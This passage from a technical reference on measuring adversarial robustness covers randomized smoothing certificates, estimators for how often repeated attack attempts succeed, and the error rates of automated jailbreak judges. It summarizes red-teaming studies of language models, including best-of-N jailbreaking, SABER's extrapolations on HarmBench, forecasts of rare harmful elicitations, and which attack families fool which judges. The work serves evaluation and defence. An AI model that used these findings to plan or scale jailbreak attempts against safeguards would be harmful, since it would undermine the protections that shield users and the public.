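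They suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. But each correlation comes from 25 images on one network, so it shows only that images which resist random changes also tend to resist attacks on that network, not that hardness ranks different networks correctly. Two measures can also correlate closely even when one is ten times the other, so an image's hardness can't be used as a safe distance.

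The reported savings in draws need the same caution as the example. On the digit networks with a limit of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.001, PROVERO averaged 80,424 draws per image, 687 times fewer than its baseline. But an exact binomial calculation shows that a single fixed-size test of about 10,550 draws, returning "yes" for up to four evasions, would give the same guarantee. Wald's test would stop after about 4,600 draws if none were evasions. Most images had a very low density, so PROVERO usually had to run its whole series of tests.

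### When the noise belongs to the classifier

Sampling can support a claim about every attack in the attack space if the classifier itself is random in the right way. Suppose a spam filter picks 4 of a message's 20 words at random, uses a simpler classifier to label them as spam or not spam, and repeats this many times. It blocks the message if most of the labels are spam.

An attacker who changes one word can affect a vote only if that word is among the four, which happens with probability $4/20=0.2$. Changing any one word therefore lowers the probability of a spam vote by at most 0.2, whatever replaces it. If the original probability is above 0.7, the new one is above 0.5 and the spam label survives every one-word attack. The evaluator therefore only has to decide whether the original probability is above 0.7. Twenty spam votes in a row show this with an error probability of at most 0.001,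 since $0.7^{20}\approx 0.0008$.

In the rest of this reference, random alterations stand for what an attacker might do, but a real attacker can choose different ones. Here the filter draws the words after the attacker has sent the message, so the attacker can't choose which words it draws. The certificate applies only to this voting filter, and the simpler classifier could still fail when given the whole message.

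Randomized smoothing applies the same idea to images and other inputs. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label on a noisy copy. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability after any change of length at most $r$ is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

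where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula comes from the overlap between the noise around the original image and the noise around the altered one. The label can't change as long as the result is above one half, so the evaluator can certify radius $r$ if $p_A$ is above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. For $r=\sigma$, that means a probability above 0.841. As *RRISE* (2026), a paper on predicting such radii more cheaply, notes, the guarantee covers any perturbation within the radius, whatever its source.

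The certificate covers only attacks of limited length. It shows that the label stays the same, but that label may be incorrect. Since $p_A$ comes from a sample, there is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

### Certifying with fewer noisy copies

Evaluators usually classify 100,000 noisy copies of each input, with an error probability of 0.001. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that ten copies might be enough to see that an input can't be certified, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. If 100,000 are too few, the evaluator has used up the error allowance and can't simply add more.

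*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth and others, 2021) describes an earlier method that works in stages. The evaluator classifies a small batch of copies, then certifies the radius, gives up or moves on to a much larger batch. If the last stage is also inconclusive, the evaluator abstains. Each stage gets an equal share of the error allowance.

Voráček replaced the stages with confidence sequences. One version checks exact binomial intervals at growing sample sizes, and the other uses betting. In both, the evaluator stops when the whole interval for $p_A$ is on one side of the required probability. Wald's test is less suitable here because it needs a second rate, and nobody knows $p_A$ in advance. Voráček gives the test the true probability and uses it as an unattainable ideal.

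The table shows the average number of copies per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages, as in Horváth and others | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Binomial intervals at growing sample sizes | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting saved 40% to 73% compared with the stages. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the experiment, the savings were 17% to 47%, so they depend a lot on the network. They also depend on how many images are close to the limit, because this task has no tolerance and the number of copies grows without bound as $p_A$ approaches the required probability. An evaluator who gives up on an image close to the limit loses a certificate but doesn't issue a false one.

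Another approach chooses the sample size for each input from a rough first estimate. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that this made certification on ImageNet more than four times as fast, with a controlled reduction of 0.10 in the certified radius. Voráček notes that the rule is a heuristic and that a confidence sequence can serve the same purpose with a guarantee. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends betting to classifiers that return scores instead of a single label.

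Each copy takes more computation when the model is large, so the number of copies matters more. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a fixed 200 copies because each one requires a call to a language model. At an error probability of 0.001, even if all 200 labels are identical, the evaluator can conclude only that $p_A$ is above 0.966, which limits the certified radius to about $1.8\sigma$. With 100,000 identical labels, the limit would be $3.8\sigma$. But if the operator needs only a radius of $\sigma$, the evaluator can stop if the first 40 labels are identical.

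Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a substitute that needs fewer classifications. A simple version approves an input when the classifier's top score is above a cut-off, which they set using a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 classifications per image. The substitute certified 56% with 51 per image, 50 of which were needed to find the most common label. Running the full certificate on every image that the substitute rejected raised the total to 72%, with an average of 829 classifications per image.

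The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will both have their label changed by an attack and be approved by the substitute. This limit covers every permitted change to an input, but it assumes that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the cut-off. An attacker who also supplies the original inputs, as a spammer does, could send only the kinds on which the substitute fails, and the limit would no longer apply.

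## Estimating what repeated attempts achieve

A spammer whose message is blocked can usually send another version. The $N$-attempt loss is the average chance, over inputs, that at least one of $N$ versions gets through. The evaluator doesn't know the evasion rates and must estimate the loss from only $n$ draws on each input. A simple unbiased estimate exists if $n$ is at least $N$. If $n$ is smaller, the estimate depends on assumptions about evasion rates too low for the evaluator to measure.

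### With at least N draws per input

Suppose $c$ of the $n$ attacks drawn on an input are evasions. For $N \le n$, the estimate of the chance that $N$ attempts succeed is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}} .$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $N$ of the $n$ draws, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain no evasion. The estimate is therefore the share of groups of $N$ draws that contain at least one evasion. With 2 evasions in 100 draws and $N=10$, it is $1-\frac{90\times 89}{100\times 99}=0.191$.

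Any group of $N$ draws that the evaluator picks without looking at the results contains an evasion with probability $1-(1-\theta)^N$. The share of all groups of $N$ draws that contain an evasion has this probability as its expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar proof and credits the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and others, which used it to score programs written by language models.

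The same paper states that no unbiased estimator exists when $n<N$. The expected value of any estimate based on $c$ is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$, while $1-(1-\theta)^N$ has degree $N$, so the two can't be equal at every $\theta$.

The evaluator estimates the loss by averaging the per-input estimates over $K$ inputs. Each estimate is between 0 and 1, so the confidence bounds and confidence sequences from earlier sections apply, with inputs as the independent units. When $n=N$, every estimate is either 0 or 1, and the evaluator can move on to the next input after the first evasion.

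This is expensive for large $N$. For the message filter, whose 1,000-attempt loss is 0.35, getting a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,280 messages. Stopping at the first evasion reduces the average number of draws per message from 1,000 to about 754, but the total is still 1.7 million draws, or \$17,000 at one cent per draw. Drawing more than $N$ attacks per message helps little. With 100 messages and $N=100$, the standard error is 0.034 at 100 draws per message and can't fall below 0.029 however many draws the evaluator adds.

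### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

An evaluator with fewer than $N$ draws might estimate the evasion rate by $c/n$ and put that into the formula for repeated attempts:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)^N .$$

This plug-in estimate is too low on average. The function $g(p)=1-(1-p)^N$ is concave for $N\ge 2$, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

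$$E\left[g\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)\right]\le g\left(E\left[\frac{c}{n}\right]\right)=g(\theta).$$

When $c/n$ is too high, $g$ rises only a little because it has already flattened, and when $c/n$ is too low, $g$ falls a lot, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that for an agent that must succeed on every attempt, the function is convex and the plug-in estimate is too high.

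The bias is severe when $N$ is much larger than $n$. For example, if a message has $\theta=0.001$, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. In 100 draws, the evaluator sees no evasions about 90% of the time and reports 0. Otherwise, the evaluator usually sees one evasion and reports $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. The average report is about 9.5%.

That is also the chance that 100 attempts succeed. With $N=1{,}000$ and $n=100$, the plug-in counts an input as lost if any of the 100 sampled attacks evades the classifier and as safe if none does, so it estimates the loss from 100 attempts, not 1,000. For the message filter it gives 0.14 instead of 0.35. Testing more messages doesn't help, because every message contributes the same kind of error.

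Without any assumption about how evasion rates vary, the evaluator can still put limits on the answer. Write $L_n$ for the $n$-attempt loss. If attempts are independent, then

$$L_n\;\le\; L_N\;\le\; 1-(1-L_n)^{N/n}.$$

The upper limit also comes from Jensen's inequality, and the loss reaches it when every input has the same evasion rate. The loss is close to the lower limit when the inputs that weren't evaded in $n$ attempts can't be evaded at all. If the loss after 100 attempts is 0.138, the loss after 1,000 attempts can be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.77. An evaluator with a confidence interval for $L_n$ can substitute its endpoints into this formula, and the guarantee still holds. To get a narrower range, the evaluator has to assume something about the inputs that weren't evaded.

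### Fitting a Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the evasion rates follow a Beta distribution. Their method, SABER, estimates the shape of that distribution from a small number of attempts per input and uses it to predict a large number. The Beta distribution has a density proportional to

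$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero, which describes a set of inputs of which many are very hard to evade.

Given $\theta$, the number of evasions in $n$ independent attempts is binomial. Averaging over the possible values of $\theta$ gives the Beta-binomial distribution,

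$$P(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the inputs and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. The fit never treats $c/n$ as the true rate, so an input with no evasions counts as evidence of a low rate rather than a rate of zero.

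The chance that all $N$ attempts fail on a random input is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over the fitted distribution:

$$1-L_N=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of inputs that hold out falls as a power of the number of attempts. With $\alpha=0.3$, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves it.

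SABER's anchored formula replaces the constant in front with the success rate that the evaluator measured at $n$ attempts:

$$\hat L_N = 1-(1-\hat L_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If attacks succeed on 60% of inputs within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts success on 80% within 1,000 attempts and 90% within 10,000. The formula doesn't use $\hat\beta$, and starting from a measured success rate reduces the error if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. The success rate grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger, although the paper gets this backwards in one remark.

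A few months earlier, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had fitted the same distribution in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They also proposed spending more of the budget on hard inputs by always attacking the input with the fewest successes so far. For a related estimator, they derive the best allocation and find that the inputs most worth attacking have an evasion rate of about $1/(2N)$. Attacks on an input with a much higher rate will almost certainly succeed within $N$ attempts, and attacks on one with a much lower rate will probably all fail, so measuring either rate more accurately changes the prediction little. If some inputs can't be evaded, the fewest-successes rule eventually spends all the remaining budget on them, because attacks on them never succeed.

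### The test on 159 harmful requests

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing language models. They used all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000.

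The anchored formula was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the baseline by 12.04. (The introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average to 1.66.) The table shows five of the 12 combinations. The judge is HarmBench's own classifier except where noted.

| Attack and target | True rate at 1,000 | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned suffixes, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
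| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini (second judge) | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random text changes, Llama | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewritten requests, Llama | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The 86% reduction in error is relative to the plug-in estimate, which at these settings is equivalent to assuming that the last 900 attempts achieve nothing. Almost any sensible extrapolation would beat that baseline, so the reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Still, an average error of 1.66 points is small for a tenfold extrapolation.

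The true rates were all above 72%, and on eight of the 12 combinations they were above 92%. There isn't much room for error near 100%, and this test doesn't show how well the method would predict the loss of a filter that stops nearly everything. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than overestimating.

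On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, learned suffixes worked better than random text changes, but by 15 attempts the random changes worked better. This result doesn't depend on the extrapolation. An evaluator who ranked the two attacks by their average-attack loss would have wrongly concluded that learned suffixes were the greater threat from repeated attempts.

SABER can also run backwards, to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate $\tau$:

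$$\hat N_\tau=n\left(\frac{1-\hat L_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict, in three cases, how many attempts would reach a 95% success rate. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these required extrapolating to even three times the number of attempts already made. Over longer ranges, the exponent $1/\hat\alpha$ magnifies small errors. If attacks succeed on 63% of requests within 100 attempts, the formula gives 27 million attempts for 95% when $\hat\alpha$ is 0.16 and 62 million when it is 0.15.

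The evaluator also has to choose how many attempts to make on each input. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most accurate with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 inputs. On the HarmBench data, 10 attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points. The average error was about 3.4 points both with five attempts on each of the 159 requests and with 20 attempts on each of 40 requests.

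The anchored formula's confidence interval accounts only for error in $\hat\alpha$, treating $\hat L_n$ as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population and attacks succeed on 60% of them within $n$ attempts, $\hat L_n$ has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. The results also depend on the judge. Against Llama, the true success rate of random text changes was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other, and false successes accumulate with every attempt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a judge had to confirm each success ten times instead of once.

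### Where the power law comes from

On any one input, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-\theta)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. But Hughes and others, who introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024, found that success over a set of requests grew much more slowly and roughly followed a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

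After $N$ attempts, an attack has almost certainly succeeded on any given input with an evasion rate well above $1/N$, and probably has not on one with a rate well below $1/N$. The share of inputs with no successful attack is therefore roughly the share with evasion rates below $1/N$. If the density of evasion rates near zero is proportional to $\theta^{b-1}$, that share is proportional to $N^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this shape near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. One model in Hughes and others' data, Llama 3 8B, departed from the power law. Attacks succeeded on all its requests within the attempts made, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

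Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 therefore depends on how many inputs have evasion rates between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. Most inputs near the lower end of that range produce no evasions in 100 attempts. Fitting a Beta distribution estimates how many inputs fall in the range by extrapolating from the pattern at higher rates.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law. It also finds that success grows at a different rate when an attacker sends new variants of a request than when they ask for more answers to the same variant. A value of $\alpha$ fitted to one kind of attempt therefore can't be used for the other.

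Hughes and others fitted a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes, which avoids choosing a distribution. But Kazdan and colleagues point out that the points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. In their tests on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data, the straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and their own Beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate.

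### Inputs that cannot be evaded

A Beta distribution gives zero probability to an evasion rate of exactly zero, so the predicted loss tends to 1 as attempts increase, whatever the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But the message filter's true loss levels off at 0.5, because half its messages have no evading variant.

The prediction need not be too high at every number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on each of a very large number of messages, so that chance barely affects the fit. The best-fitting $\alpha$ is then just under 0.05.

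| Attempts | True loss | Plug-in | Anchored Beta prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

At 1,000 attempts the prediction is a third too low. The safe half of the messages pulls the fitted distribution towards zero, so the fit places too few messages around 0.001, where 40% of them are. The prediction also doesn't level off, but this makes it too high only beyond 10 million attempts. Kazdan and colleagues warn that even with unlimited data, their prediction converges to that of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true loss.

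Feng and colleagues checked the fit of the Beta distribution on their 12 combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. They suspect that the three that didn't pass have too many requests that almost always or almost never succeed. Passing is weak evidence of a good fit, since a test on 159 requests can miss a moderate misfit, and the extrapolation depends most on the part of the distribution that the data show least clearly.

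An appendix extends the model so that a fraction $\pi$ of inputs has an evasion rate of exactly zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The predicted loss then levels off at $1-\pi$. This would suit the message filter better, but $\pi$ is hard to estimate. An input with an evasion rate of one in a million survives 100 attempts 99.99% of the time, so those attempts can rarely distinguish it from an input with a rate of zero. The fitted value of $\pi$ therefore depends mainly on the shape of the distribution assumed for the other inputs. An evaluator could fit both versions and report both predictions. If the predictions differ widely at the $N$ that matters, the next draws should go to inputs with no successful evasions so far.

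### Attempts that are not independent

All these estimates assume that attempts on the same input are independent draws with the same chance of success. Repeated draws can violate this assumption without the evaluator noticing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its own tests. One attack always produced the same text for a given request, and the target model was set to always give its most likely answer, so the hundred draws per request were in effect a single attempt.

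They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of draws. After they made the model's answers random and reran everything, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

After repairing the draws, Zhang and colleagues found that a defence's success against single draws poorly predicted its success against repeated ones. On one model, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single draws failed on 12 of 100 requests within 100 attempts. Another defence stopped only 95.6% of single draws but failed on 10 requests. The first defence had far fewer failures, but they were spread over more requests, which helps an attacker who needs one success per request.

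Attackers who keep track of their attempts do better than the formulas predict, even if they learn very little. Suppose a message has 1,000 variants, one of which evades the filter. A spammer who draws at random 1,000 times succeeds 63% of the time, because some draws repeat earlier ones, while a spammer who never repeats a variant is certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. This makes no practical difference for a 20-word message with $5^{20}$ variants, but it does for a short list of known tricks.

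An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is harder to allow for. A spammer might need about 300 refusals to work out which three words trigger the keyword filter, and then get through every time. The first 100 attempts would show only a low, steady success rate, and any curve fitted to them would miss the jump. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use the results of earlier attempts. To estimate what such an attacker achieves in $N$ attempts, the evaluator has to run campaigns of $N$ attempts, each from a fresh start, and count how many succeed. A shorter campaign gives a lower limit on the loss, but the upper limit $1-(1-L_n)^{N/n}$ no longer holds.

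### Forecasting the most effective of many new attacks

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how often the best of many attacks will succeed. If attackers share what works, one prompt that succeeds half the time does more damage than thousands that almost never succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test 1,000 or fewer prompts and use the results to forecast the success probability of the most effective prompt among tens of thousands.

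A language model that samples its answers has some probability $p_i$ of giving a harmful answer to prompt $i$. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. It can be very small without being zero, so a prompt that fails in testing still carries information. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure $p_i$ for each of the $m$ test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises as $p_i$ rises.
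3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln P(\psi_i>\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $P$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, by setting the left-hand side to $\ln(1/n)$, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume the scores behave this way, and support the assumption with an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

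Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a success probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for the best of 10,000 prompts is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.002. For the best of 100,000, it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 0.017. Evaluators could therefore use a test in which no prompt worked to forecast one that works about once in 60 tries.

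Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. In the main tests, they computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which didn't require sampling any answers.

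The average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of the highest probability was 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2,500. A log-normal fit, which uses all the prompts instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4.

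The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability less often than the log-normal fit did, 34% of the time compared with 72%. It also improved more with larger tests, while the log-normal fit barely improved when the number of test prompts rose from 100 to 1,000.

A model can word the same harmful information in many ways, and a test for one specific sentence covers only one of them. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a key term. Their predictions had an average logarithmic error of only 0.17, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. This test is closer to real use, but it needs hundreds of answers per prompt.

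The method can also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts works when the attacker tries each once. This chance is close to the N-attempt loss for a single harmful request. The average logarithmic error for these forecasts was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The attackers in these experiments didn't adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues leave that case to later work. Because each line is fitted to only ten points, a forecast can also change a lot from one set of test prompts to another. An evaluator can measure this variation by dividing the test prompts into several sets and making a separate forecast from each.

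## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

So far, we have assumed that the judge labels every attack correctly. When a filter blocks nearly every attack, the failed attacks that the judge wrongly labels as successful can outnumber the real successes.

### When an altered input counts as an evasion

For an attack to count as an evasion, the classifier must mislabel the altered input, and the input must still do what the attacker wanted. The evaluator can check the first condition by reading the label, but the second takes more work to check, and evaluators who skip it overstate the loss.

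An attack succeeds only if the altered malware still runs and does its damage. Changing a single byte can break a program, as *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) points out, and running every altered file in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) takes too long. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that simpler tests, which only install and launch an altered app, overstate attack success because the app may no longer do its job. Sandbox results are sometimes wrong too. *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and altered malware five times each and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases, but some of the differences may have been ordinary variation between runs.

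An attack that alters text should count as a success only if the text keeps its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier mislabels a review. One attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review, and the label went from positive to negative. This was counted as a success, but the new label was arguably correct. When Morris and colleagues set stricter limits on how much the meaning could change and added a grammar check, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%.

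The lower figure would be too strict for a spammer whose readers tolerate bad grammar. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists further conditions, including that the altered object looks plausible and that the change survives any clean-up before classification. The evaluator has to decide which of these conditions the attacker needs to meet. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) has people check whether altered sentences kept their meaning, and reports a "real" success rate alongside the automatic one.

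### How judge errors enter the estimate

Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it reports a success when the attack failed. Let $d$ be its true-positive rate, the probability that it recognises a real evasion. If the true average-attack loss is $L$, the judge reports successes at the rate

$$R = dL + f(1-L).$$

If $f$ is 0.001 and $d$ is 0.9, the reported rate for the message filter is 0.01035, close to its loss of 0.0104. The false successes nearly offset the missed evasions, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

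The same judge is useless for estimating what 1,000 attempts achieve. If all $K$ attempts on a message fail and the judge's errors are independent, it still reports at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-f)^K,$$

which is 63% for $f=0.001$ and $K=1{,}000$. Half the messages in the example have no evading variant, and the judge would report a success on 63% of those. Over all messages, the reported 1,000-attempt loss is 0.76, while the true one is 0.35. A judge that is accurate enough for single attacks can therefore be far too inaccurate for the $N$-attempt estimators.

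Stopping at the judge's first reported success makes this worse, in addition to the bias that any such stopping rule causes. If no attack on a message can succeed, only a mistake by the judge can end the search. In the example, about two-thirds of the first reported successes are false.

The evaluator can instead have a person check each success the judge reports, and keep sampling attacks until one is real or the attempts run out. This takes about 1.1 hand checks per message and lowers the estimate to 0.34, which is slightly too low because the judge misses a tenth of the real evasions.

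A search that uses the judge's score to choose its next attack selects for the judge's errors more directly, because it treats any input that fools the judge as progress. The judge that guides the search should therefore not also decide whether the final attack succeeded.

### The same attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of attack on three small open-weight language models, with 50 harmful requests per model. They judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. A language model checked whether the response refused, and how specific and convincing it was.

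In a separate experiment, they sent 50 unaltered requests to one of the models, Llama 2, 100 times each. The last row of the table gives the share of requests with at least one reported success.

| Test | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
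| Unaltered requests, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The attack in less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under keyword matching, ranking first of the eight families, but in 4 of 150 under the model judge, ranking last. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses picked for review only translated the request back into English, which didn't help the attacker even though the responses contained no refusal phrase.

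Repetition may also explain much of the 100% in the last row. With one response per request, keyword matching found no successes among the 50 requests, which is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 5%. At that rate, 100 harmless responses per request would produce at least one false success for every one of the 50 requests about three times in four.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between judges, such as the model judge and keyword matching, doesn't show which one is mistaken, since they may also define success differently. The first two rows show that the classifier isn't simply a stricter or more lenient version of the model judge. Nobody had checked the model judge against independent human labels in this setting. An informal reading of the repeated responses suggested a success rate of about 42%, which is closest to the model judge's rate, but it relied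 on one author's sense of what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment and claim no statistical significance for the differences.

### How accurate automated judges are

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two collections of responses. The best was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false-positive rate was 5.8% on the first collection and 3.9% on the second. The figures for a simpler judge, JailbreakBench, imply a rate of about 12% on the second collection.

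At a rate of 3.9%, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success 33% of the time. But the second collection leaves out explicit refusals, which are easy to judge. A model that mostly refuses outright would probably produce fewer false successes per attempt, so an evaluator can't assume the published rate applies. The estimate is also rough, since it comes from 10 errors in 257 failed attacks and has a 95% interval of 1.9% to 7.0%.

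*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary responses, which have not already been flagged, but an evaluator who stops at the first success is left with flagged ones.

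*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. On one small model, this moved the attack with the highest reported rate, which tries many random variants of each request, to last place. The correction suits an evaluator who keeps one flagged response per request. If a request has several, the attack succeeds when at least one is a real success, so the corrected rate can be too low. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. It also found that agreement among judges was a poor guide to whether they were right, so adding more judges may not help.

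### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the equation for the reported rate gives

$$L = \frac{R-f}{d-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which dealt with medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges and estimates $f$ and $d$ from a hand-labelled sample.

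Suppose the judge reports successes at a rate of 0.012, with a false positive rate of $f=0.01$ and a detection rate of $d=0.9$. The corrected loss is $0.002/0.89 \approx 0.0022$, and about five in six reported successes are false.

The correction subtracts two numbers that are nearly equal, so a small error in either one matters a great deal. Let $n$ be the number of attacks the judge labels, and let $n_f$ and $n_d$ be the numbers of hand-labelled failures and evasions used to estimate $f$ and $d$. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance, which in this notation is

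$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+\frac{f(1-f)(1-L)^2}{n_f}+\frac{d(1-d)L^2}{n_d}\right].$$

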